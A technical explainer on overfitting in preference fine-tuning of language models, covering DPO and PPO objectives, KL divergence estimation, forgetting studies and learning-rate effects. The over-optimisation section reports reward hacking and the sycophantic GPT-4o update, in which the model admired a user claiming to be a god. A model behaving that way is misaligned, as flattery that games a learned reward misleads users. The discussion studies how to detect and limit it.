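# Early stopping, low learning rates and supervised-loss mixing in preference fine-tuning

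## What preference fine-tuning optimises and how it overfits

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgments, made by people or by another model standing in for them, about which of two responses is better. This stage does much to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. But the judgments capture only part of what people want, and training that goes too far keeps improving the measured preference while something else gets worse. Developers can limit the damage by using a low learning rate, stopping early, or keeping an ordinary supervised loss in the objective.

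### The training stages

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining adjusts the model's weights on a very large body of text so that the actual next token gets a high probability. After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with text about senators, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

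Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The loss is still the negative log-probability of the text, but the text now consists of example responses to prompts. Most later work adapts the procedure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts.

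Ouyang and colleagues then had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model. During PPO, the model generates responses to 31,000 new prompts that have no human labels, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler alternative that trains the model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model or new samples.

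Current recipes have more stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, then a short round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Other developers repeat the cycle many times or train specialist models and merge them. In such recipes, preference fine-tuning often starts from a model that already has mathematical and coding skills worth keeping.

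### The objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write both routes in one notation. They start from the Bradley-Terry model of a choice between two responses:

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(s_1-s_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}, \qquad s_i = r^*(x,y_i)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $r^*$ scores the quality of a response, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of one gives a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of three gives 95%. Nobody observes $r^*$, so a reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, approximates it. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$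 over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

The reinforcement learning stage then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that the stage started from, usually the SFT model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the trained model's own responses to them. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the same responses. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient $\beta$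 sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference model. Lambert reports that most implementations still use this KL penalty in 2026.

The model that optimises the objective exactly multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If response A scores one point more than response B, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 2.7 with $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 with $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.1$, even a half-point error in the reward model shifts the odds nearly 150-fold. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves, but an error in the score moves it as much as a real difference in quality of the same size.

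DPO comes from running this solution backwards. Rafailov and colleagues express the reward through the model that would be optimal for it, as $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is a loss on the model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{pairs}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

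The average now runs over the collected pairs, and $g(y)$ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely a response is after training than under the reference model. The loss depends only on the gap in $g$ between the two responses, and it falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. If the log-probability of the chosen response drops by 2 nats and that of the rejected response drops by 5, the loss therefore falls, even though the chosen response is now about seven times less likely.

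The loss on a single pair also has no minimum at any finite gap between the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the model learns to order the pair as labelled, but never reaches zero. A model with enough capacity can therefore keep widening the gap on pairs it already orders that way, including mislabelled ones.

### Three failures under one name

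Practitioners say "overfitting" when any of three things has gone wrong, and the cures differ.

The simplest form of overfitting is memorising the preference data. The model, or the reward model, fits the particular pairs it trained on and gets worse at predicting judgments on new pairs of the same kind. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted in a single epoch (one pass over the data) when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, because each response appeared in as many as eight pairs and so contributed to as many as eight separate updates. They fixed this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into one batch element. This overfitting can be detected on held-out pairs, but a worse held-out loss does not always mean a worse model. In the same project, the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, yet further epochs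 still improved both reward-model scores and human ratings.

In over-optimisation, by contrast, the model does get better at earning the reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how this usually happens. Early in training, higher scores go with higher quality. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features such as length or an agreeable tone dominate the score. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration. Preference data that gives too much weight to supportiveness can reinforce such behaviour.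 This example doesn't show how quality changed during training, but where researchers have plotted that curve, true quality first rises and then falls as KL divergence grows.

These two failures can make each other worse. A reward model that has memorised its comparisons will score some outputs too highly, and PPO will train the policy to produce them. A better-trained reward model helps in that case, but not when the labellers' judgments themselves fail to reflect what users want.

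Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the preference data doesn't cover. InstructGPT became worse than GPT-3 at translating French into English when Ouyang and colleagues trained it with PPO alone. The KL penalty offers only partial protection because it compares the model with its reference only on the preference prompts. A model can stay close to its reference when it answers customer requests and still drift when it translates.

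Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted the loss of older skills with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, entirely because it trained on the model's own samples instead of a fixed dataset. DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset, so it should be more prone to forgetting than PPO if the finding carries over, though the comparison Lambert describes was between reinforcement learning and SFT.

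### Three remedies, and three supervised losses

A low learning rate reduces the size of each optimiser step. Early stopping reduces the number of steps, either by ending the run or by going back to an earlier checkpoint. A supervised term changes the objective by adding the log-likelihood of some fixed text to the preference signal, so training must also keep that text probable.

Low learning rates and early stopping don't change the objective, so a long enough run would still move toward the same flawed optimum. They work only if the useful changes happen before the harmful ones. A supervised loss term moves the optimum, as does the KL penalty. Since a standard setup already includes the KL penalty, the practical question is what benefit each of the three remedies adds beyond it.

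The effect of the supervised term depends a lot on which text it uses. Mixing in "the original supervised loss" can mean any of three things.

The supervised loss mixed into preference fine-tuning can be the pretraining loss, an approach called a pretraining mix. Ouyang and colleagues did this in PPO-ptx, a variant of PPO that adds the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}[\log\pi_\theta(x)]$ to the objective, where $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$ is the pretraining text and $\gamma$ is the term's weight. The text is far more varied than any preference dataset, so the term can help preserve abilities that the preference prompts never exercise. It also rewards the model for imitating web pages, which a chat assistant isn't meant to do.

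The SFT loss is computed on the demonstrations from the previous stage, so it preserves the answer format and the skills those demonstrations contain. If they include no translation, the loss does not directly protect the model's ability to translate.

The third option adds a loss on the chosen responses in the preference pairs and uses no outside text. Lambert gives a form for DPO in which the log-probability of the chosen response, divided by its length, enters the loss with weight $\alpha$. This fixes the problem noted above, where the chosen response loses probability while the DPO loss improves. It is the weakest of the three defences against forgetting, because it uses the same narrow set of prompts that caused the forgetting. It may also increase memorisation, since a second loss term now trains the model to fit the same responses.

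A supervised loss protects an ability only when its text exercises that ability, and it can destroy one when its text is narrow. Lambert describes a study by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to follow directions through city streets. SFT on instructions that used compass directions cut the model's accuracy on instructions that used left and right from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning on the same task raised it to 91.8%.

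### Mixed objectives before chat models

Researchers combined likelihood with a reward before chat assistants existed. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a translation model on likelihood until it converged and then refined it with reinforcement learning. The reward measured how many short word sequences a translation shared with a human reference. To stabilise the second phase, they added the likelihood objective, with a weight of 0.017, to the reinforcement learning objective. They stopped training when BLEU, a standard overlap score, no longer improved on a development set.

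BLEU for an ensemble of eight English-to-French models rose from 40.35 to 41.16 after refinement with reinforcement learning, while the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. Wu and colleagues point out that the human evaluation covered only 500 examples and that the BLEU gain was small. They also acknowledge that BLEU may not match what people value, and they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data. Their stopping rule could not have detected such a mismatch, because it was based on the same kind of score that the training optimised.

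In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) compared summarisation models trained with maximum likelihood, reinforcement learning on ROUGE (an overlap score for summaries), and a weighted sum of the two objectives. They used a learning rate of 0.001 for likelihood training and 0.0001 for the other two. Human evaluators rated 100 summaries from each model on a scale of 1 to 10.

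| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with reinforcement learning alone produced the highest ROUGE scores, but readers rated the summaries poorly. One summary, of a report on a Grand Prix, scored higher on ROUGE-1 than those from the other two methods, even though it ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and stray full stops. The mixed objective scored about 1.3 ROUGE points lower but received better human ratings than both alternatives. Its likelihood term had a weight of only 0.0016, but the weight also corrects for the different sizes of the two losses, so a small value doesn't necessarily mean the term had little influence.

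That is good evidence that a supervised term can restrain over-optimisation, at least where the reward is as crude as word overlap and no KL penalty also limits it. It does not show whether the term reduces forgetting. Paulus and colleagues trained a model for one task, using the same reference summaries for the likelihood targets and the reward, so the model had no wider set of abilities to lose.

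## What to measure during training

In the summarisation experiment by Paulus and colleagues, the training score rose while the summaries became harder to read, a problem visible only in the human ratings. Judged by reward or loss alone, the run would have looked successful. A developer therefore needs four other measurements before tuning a learning rate or a stopping point: KL divergence from the reference model, a judgment of quality from outside the training signal, benchmarks of prior abilities, and the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses. The developer should run the benchmarks and quality judgments on the reference model before the first update to get a baseline.

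### Estimating KL divergence

KL divergence is an average over every response the model could give. There are infinitely many, so developers estimate it from samples. The trained model generates responses to a set of prompts, and both models then score the same tokens. Summing the differences in log-probability over a response gives its log-ratio:

$$\ell(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

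Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The estimate is the average of $\ell$ over the sampled responses. If three 200-token responses have log-ratios of 12, 8 and 10 nats, the estimate is 10 nats per response, or 0.05 nats per token. The response with a log-ratio of 10 nats is about 22,000 times more likely under the trained model than under the reference model, although each of its tokens is on average only about 5% more likely.

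People often confuse per-token KL with per-response KL, which is 200 times larger for a 200-token response. The code in *Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course sums over the tokens, which gives the per-response figure, but other logs report a token average under the same label, "KL". If per-token KL stays at 0.05 nats while answers grow from 200 to 400 tokens, per-response KL rises from 10 to 20 nats. It is safest to log both, along with the average response length.

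A log may also use "KL" for the divergence between the model that generated a batch and the model after it has trained on that batch. Lambert reports that recent recipes for tool-using models are meant to control this kind of divergence, and that some, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Models trained without that penalty can still drift from their starting point, and measuring the drift requires a frozen copy of the starting model, even if training never uses it.

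The plain average is correct in expectation but noisy. A log-ratio is negative whenever the reference model gives the response a higher probability, so a small sample can yield a negative estimate even though the KL divergence is never negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares the plain average with two alternatives. One is John Schulman's widely used estimator, which adds $e^{-\ell}-1$ to each log-ratio $\ell$. The added term averages to zero over all possible responses and keeps every contribution non-negative. But a single response with a log-ratio of −10 contributes about 22,000, and the variance can be unbounded. In the example above, the added term is almost exactly −1 for all three responses, so the estimate is 9 instead of 10, and only rare responses with negative log-ratios would make up the difference.

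Amini and colleagues propose computing the exact KL divergence between the two models' complete next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response, then summing over positions. This estimate is also unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain average. The models already compute these distributions when they score the tokens, so the estimate adds no computational overhead. In tests on GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, it was the most stable of the methods compared.

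Even with a better estimator, the measured divergence is an average over the chosen prompts, so it can hide large values on a few of them. If 98 prompts show a divergence of 5 nats and two show 100, the average is an unremarkable 6.9. The average also doesn't directly measure divergence on prompts outside the set. A second, fixed set of prompts from tasks that the preference data omits is easy to add, and its average should be kept separate from the first.

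KL divergence measures only how far the model has moved from the reference model. Lambert treats a very large value as a likely sign of a bug or a broken model, but he shows a healthy run in which KL divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. That run rewarded answers that a program could check. When the reward comes from a learned model of preferences, the same two curves can also occur with over-optimisation.

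### RL's Razor: does KL divergence predict forgetting?

KL divergence on the training prompts might still be an indirect sign of damage elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several sampled responses to a prompt relative to one another. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured what the language models forgot on six benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

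Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With reinforcement learning, prior abilities stayed nearly constant as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss of prior abilities. On the chemistry task, SFT showed the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

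To look for a cause, they needed far more runs than were feasible with language models, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, where any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4. They then trained it on parity alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence on the parity task, the SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Lambert quotes this figure, which is for the image classifier. The same kind of fit for the language models had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

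The KL divergence in these fits has the opposite direction to the usual penalty. It averages $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-\log\pi_\theta$ over the reference model's outputs, so estimating it for a language model requires samples from the reference model. In the classifier, KL divergence in the penalty's direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved gave $R^2$ values of only 0.34 to 0.58.

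Shenfeld and colleagues also intervened on KL divergence directly. For the classifier, they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than the fit because it shows that SFT loses its disadvantage when its targets stay close to the model's existing outputs.

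Shenfeld and colleagues explain the behaviour of reinforcement learning by noting that it reweights answers the model already gives, so it tends towards the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. If the model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, that distribution keeps the correct answers in their existing proportions and drops the rest, which puts it $\log 4$, or 1.4 nats, from the starting point. SFT examples from another model may be just as correct but much further away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest solution under certain conditions, but neural networks do not generally meet them.

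Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on responses that the current model generates (on-policy data) and can lower the probability of wrong answers. An ablation on the chemistry task tested these two differences separately. A variant that learned only from its own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while SimPO, a relative of DPO that learned from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect responses, behaved like SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, which is also a possible remedy. The SimPO result is this work's closest evidence on preference fine-tuning, and it strengthens the case that DPO on a fixed dataset is prone to forgetting.

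No experiment in *RL's Razor* used human preferences or a learned reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older knowledge, and they don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently reached the same conclusion about on-policy data. In most of their comparisons, removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting. But they found KL divergence to be a weaker predictor. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, and some individual results ran the other way:

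| Model and new task | Training | KL divergence | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | SFT on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | SFT on a larger model's answers | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | SFT on its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | SFT on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
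| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

KL values differ greatly in scale between tasks, so pooling them probably weakens the correlation. But the two Llama runs on general knowledge share a task, and the model with the larger divergence still forgot less. No single KL threshold could separate the safe runs from the harmful ones in this table. KL divergence is more useful for comparing runs that share a task and a method.

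Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report another exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. In their small study, one 3-billion-parameter model kept more prior ability after reinforcement learning than after SFT, even though reinforcement learning produced a larger KL divergence. They measured KL divergence on the tests of older abilities, whereas *RL's Razor* measures it on the new task, and they began reinforcement learning from the SFT model. Their result therefore doesn't directly refute *RL's Razor*, but it is a reason to test abilities directly instead of inferring them from KL divergence.

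### Quality outside the training signal

An outside judgment of quality should use prompts and judges that were not part of training. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. They also hired labellers who had produced none of the training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. In a separate check, reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had not trained on with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set. So the system had learned more than the preferences of a few individuals. But both groups of labellers came from the same vendors and mostly judged requests written by other people, so a mistake they all shared could go unnoticed.

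Human comparisons are also noisy. The original labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints. A second model can judge far more responses at low cost, but it may make the same errors as the reward model if it was trained on similar data.

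Loss can be a misleading measure even on held-out examples. In InstructGPT's SFT stage, reward-model scores and human ratings both kept improving after the model began to overfit on validation loss, so stopping at the lowest loss would have produced a model that people liked less. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs and selected the final SFT model by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

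This is probably because validation loss depends on the probability of one labeller's exact wording, while raters judge what the model itself writes. If training makes the model overconfident and the probability of one word in the demonstration falls from 10% to 0.1%, the loss on that word rises by 4.6 nats, but the model may use a different word and give an equally good answer. DPO loss has a similarly weak link to output quality.

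The reward model's score could serve as an independent measure here only because SFT did not optimise it. Once PPO starts optimising that score, the developer needs another independent measure.

### Prior abilities, item by item

Benchmarks of prior abilities need to cover more than the task being trained. When Chen and colleagues used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic puzzles, its accuracy on them rose by 25.5 points, but its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, fell from 41.6% to zero. Math benchmarks alone would not have shown this difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, which left the win rate at 42.0% after training on the same puzzles.

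A developer who looks only at averages can miss losses, even with a broad set of benchmarks. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so they compare answers to each question before and after training. Forgetting is the share of all questions that change from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that change from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, then loses 100 of those and gains 100 others, its accuracy stays at 70% although it has lost one in seven of its correct answers.

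Some of those changes come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $k$ options. With accuracies $a_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{post}}$ before and after training, the forgetting to expect from chance alone is

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\mathrm{post}})$$

The fraction is the share of questions the model guessed correctly before training, and the second factor is the share it gets wrong afterwards. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. Subtracting this from the 10% above leaves 7% forgetting beyond chance. The correction needs only the two accuracies and the number of options, but it doesn't account for partly learned answers that change between samples. Running the reference model twice and counting the changed answers helps check for this noise.

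Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks that cover close to 100 subject areas. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, highest in culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. In an overall average, the gains in mathematics would offset the losses in culture. These comparisons cover instruction tuning as a whole, so they do not show how much forgetting the preference stage caused.

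A newly wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, or replied with a number when the test required an option's letter. The scoring software could then miss a correct answer. A developer should read a sample of the newly wrong responses before changing the training, because a formatting fault needs a different fix from lost knowledge.

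### Chosen and rejected log-probabilities

DPO already computes the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair, so logging them adds almost no computation. The two should have separate curves, because the gap between them can grow even while the chosen response becomes less likely. Longer responses have lower log-probabilities, so each response's change from its own value under the reference model, the quantity $g$ in the DPO loss, is more informative than the raw value. The same measurements are needed on held-out pairs to distinguish a general change from memorisation.

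A fall in the chosen response's probability is a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself show that quality has dropped, because the model may have moved to another good answer. But if the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must have become more likely, and the log doesn't show which ones.

The average of $g$ over these pairs also doesn't generally estimate KL divergence, because the responses usually come from other models or from people. But if each held-out pair consists of two random samples from the reference model, the average of $-g$ over all the responses estimates KL divergence in the direction that *RL's Razor* uses. Estimating it in the direction used by the usual penalty requires new responses from the trained model, and reading some of them will also show where the missing probability went.

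## Choosing the learning rate

Once those measurements are in place, the learning rate is the first setting to choose. It scales every update, so the learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far the weights can move from the reference model. In the simplest mathematical case, halving the rate has the same effect as halving the number of steps, but experiments on language models have found differences that affect forgetting.

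### Rate times steps

Suppose training changes a single weight $w$, which starts at $w_0$, and the loss is $\tfrac12 c\,(w-w^*)^2$. The loss is lowest at $w^*$, and the curvature $c$ measures how steeply it rises on either side. The gradient is $c\,(w-w^*)$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1}-w^*=(1-\eta c)\,(w_t-w^*)$$

Each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\eta c$. After $t$ steps the remaining fraction is $(1-\eta c)^t$, which is close to $e^{-c\eta t}$ when $\eta c$ is small. The fraction of the change that the model has learned is therefore

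$$\frac{w_t-w_0}{w^*-w_0}\approx 1-e^{-c\,\eta t}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ and the number of steps $t$ affect the result only through their product $\eta t$. A run of 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.01 gives almost the same result as 100 steps at 0.1, since the product is 10 in both cases.

With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into independent directions, each with its own curvature, and the formula applies to each direction. When $\eta t=10$, gradient descent has covered almost all of the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature 1, but only about 10% along a direction with curvature 0.01. A short run therefore makes the changes that reduce the loss quickly and leaves out most of those that reduce it slowly.

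A penalty on distance from the starting weights has a similar effect. Adding $\tfrac12\lambda(w-w_0)^2$ to the loss and minimising the sum gives a learned fraction of $c/(c+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$, the two methods nearly agree where the curvature is low:

| Curvature | Learned after $\eta t=10$ | Learned with penalty $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% |
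| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% |

This helps only if the unwanted changes lie in directions of low curvature. The change that memorises one mislabelled pair probably does, because a single pair contributes little to the average loss. A bias across the whole dataset, such as a preference for long answers, affects many pairs, so the model is likely to learn it early.

The analogy is also much looser for real preference fine-tuning. A network's curvature changes as its weights move. The DPO loss on a single pair has no finite optimum, and in PPO the model generates its own training data, so the target changes too. Most developers also use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. A weight with a small gradient can then move as fast as one with a large gradient, which removes much of the selectivity in the table.

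### How far Adam can move a weight

Because of that division, each Adam update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If every update to a weight has the same sign, 1,000 steps move it by about $5\times10^{-4}$ at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, and by about 0.01 at $10^{-5}$. These are rough upper limits for a constant rate, and they ignore weight decay, which separately pulls weights towards zero. If the rate falls linearly to zero, these limits are halved.

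If the signs vary at random, most of the movement cancels and the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. The same two runs would then move a weight by only about $1.6\times10^{-5}$ and $3.2\times10^{-4}$.

A low rate gives little protection over a long run. *GeRe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 15 tasks in turn, with a peak rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 38.3. Training ran for 15 epochs per task, or about 13,000 steps in total. Even with a decaying schedule, a weight could have moved by about 0.02, twice the most it could move in 1,000 steps at $10^{-5}$.

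### A low rate compared with an early stop

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a low learning rate and an early stop are not interchangeable. They would be if only the product of the learning rate and the number of steps mattered, and a developer could then save computing time by stopping early instead of lowering the rate.

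Researchers pretrained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, much as a thought can be worded in several ways. They then ran SFT on sequences that used only half of those expansions, and tracked during training how often the model still produced the omitted half. They also replaced a retained expansion in the context with an omitted one of the same meaning, and checked whether the model's internal representation stayed the same.

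The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, but it could still interpret them in context. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more steps.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment at three learning rates, from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$. The curves for the model's output coincided when plotted against steps × rate, but those for its representations coincided only when plotted against steps × rate².

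They explain this by how Adam's updates add up. The training data push consistently against the deleted expansions, so those updates accumulate in proportion to $\eta t$. The data don't push consistently for or against the internal representations, which change only through the noise of random batches. Random updates accumulate as $\eta\sqrt{t}$, so the representations take a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$ to move a given distance. As a check, they modified the loss to ignore a token once it became sufficiently unlikely. This removed most of the consistent push against the deleted expansions, but the representations deteriorated along the same curve as before.

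The scaling makes it possible to compare a slower run with a shorter one:

| Run | Steps × rate | Steps × rate² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps at $10^{-5}$ | 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ |
| 10,000 steps at $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 | $10^{-8}$ |
| 100 steps at $10^{-5}$ | 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ |

On this account, cutting the learning rate tenfold and taking ten times as many steps should produce the same change in behaviour while moving the model only a tenth as far towards losing its representations. This requires ten times the computation of the original run. Stopping after 100 steps should protect the representations equally well, but it gives up most of the change in behaviour.

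Luo and colleagues also tested the penalty from the simple model, which pulls the weights towards their starting values. It left the early change in behaviour intact and could preserve the representations through long training. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead, and when it was strong enough, it made the model lose the representations sooner.

The same two stages appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only later. It recovered French immediately if French was added back to training before that deterioration, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. A benchmark score that falls early in a run may therefore reflect suppressed behaviour that a little more training could restore.

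For preference fine-tuning, this suggests that a low learning rate could reduce forgetting but do little to prevent over-optimisation. Abilities that the preference data never exercise may change mostly through noise, which a low rate reduces. A flawed reward, by contrast, pushes the model steadily in one direction, so a lower rate would only delay the bad behaviour. These experiments tested neither inference. Luo and colleagues studied only supervised training, leaving reinforcement learning to future work, and they compared learning rates using the artificial grammar.

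### Forgetting at equal loss

A fair test of a low learning rate lets the slower run continue until it has learned as much as the faster one. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Forgetting in Language Models*, using models of only 6 million parameters. They pretrained the models on English to a loss of 3.2 nats, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at various rates until all reached the same Spanish loss. Lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting of English.

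Once the rate was low enough, however, further cuts preserved no more English and lengthened training in inverse proportion to the rate. The two timescales may explain why. When steps × rate is fixed, steps × rate squared shrinks in proportion to the rate, so noise contributes less and less. The remaining forgetting comes from the consistent push of the new data and is the same at every low rate. To reduce it, a developer has to change the data or the objective.

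In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found the same advantage in larger models. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on Anthropic-HH, a preference dataset that they used only for SFT. They held the rate constant after a short warm-up and measured general ability on six tests. Every run lost some ability, but runs with higher rates had lost more at any given training loss.

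The higher rates had also rotated the models' internal representations further from where they started, and most of the difference arose early in training. To see why, Rofin and colleagues examined points along individual updates. A step twice as long rotated the representations about twice as far but lowered the loss by less than twice as much, because longer steps begin to overshoot. A high rate therefore rotates the representations further for the same reduction in loss.

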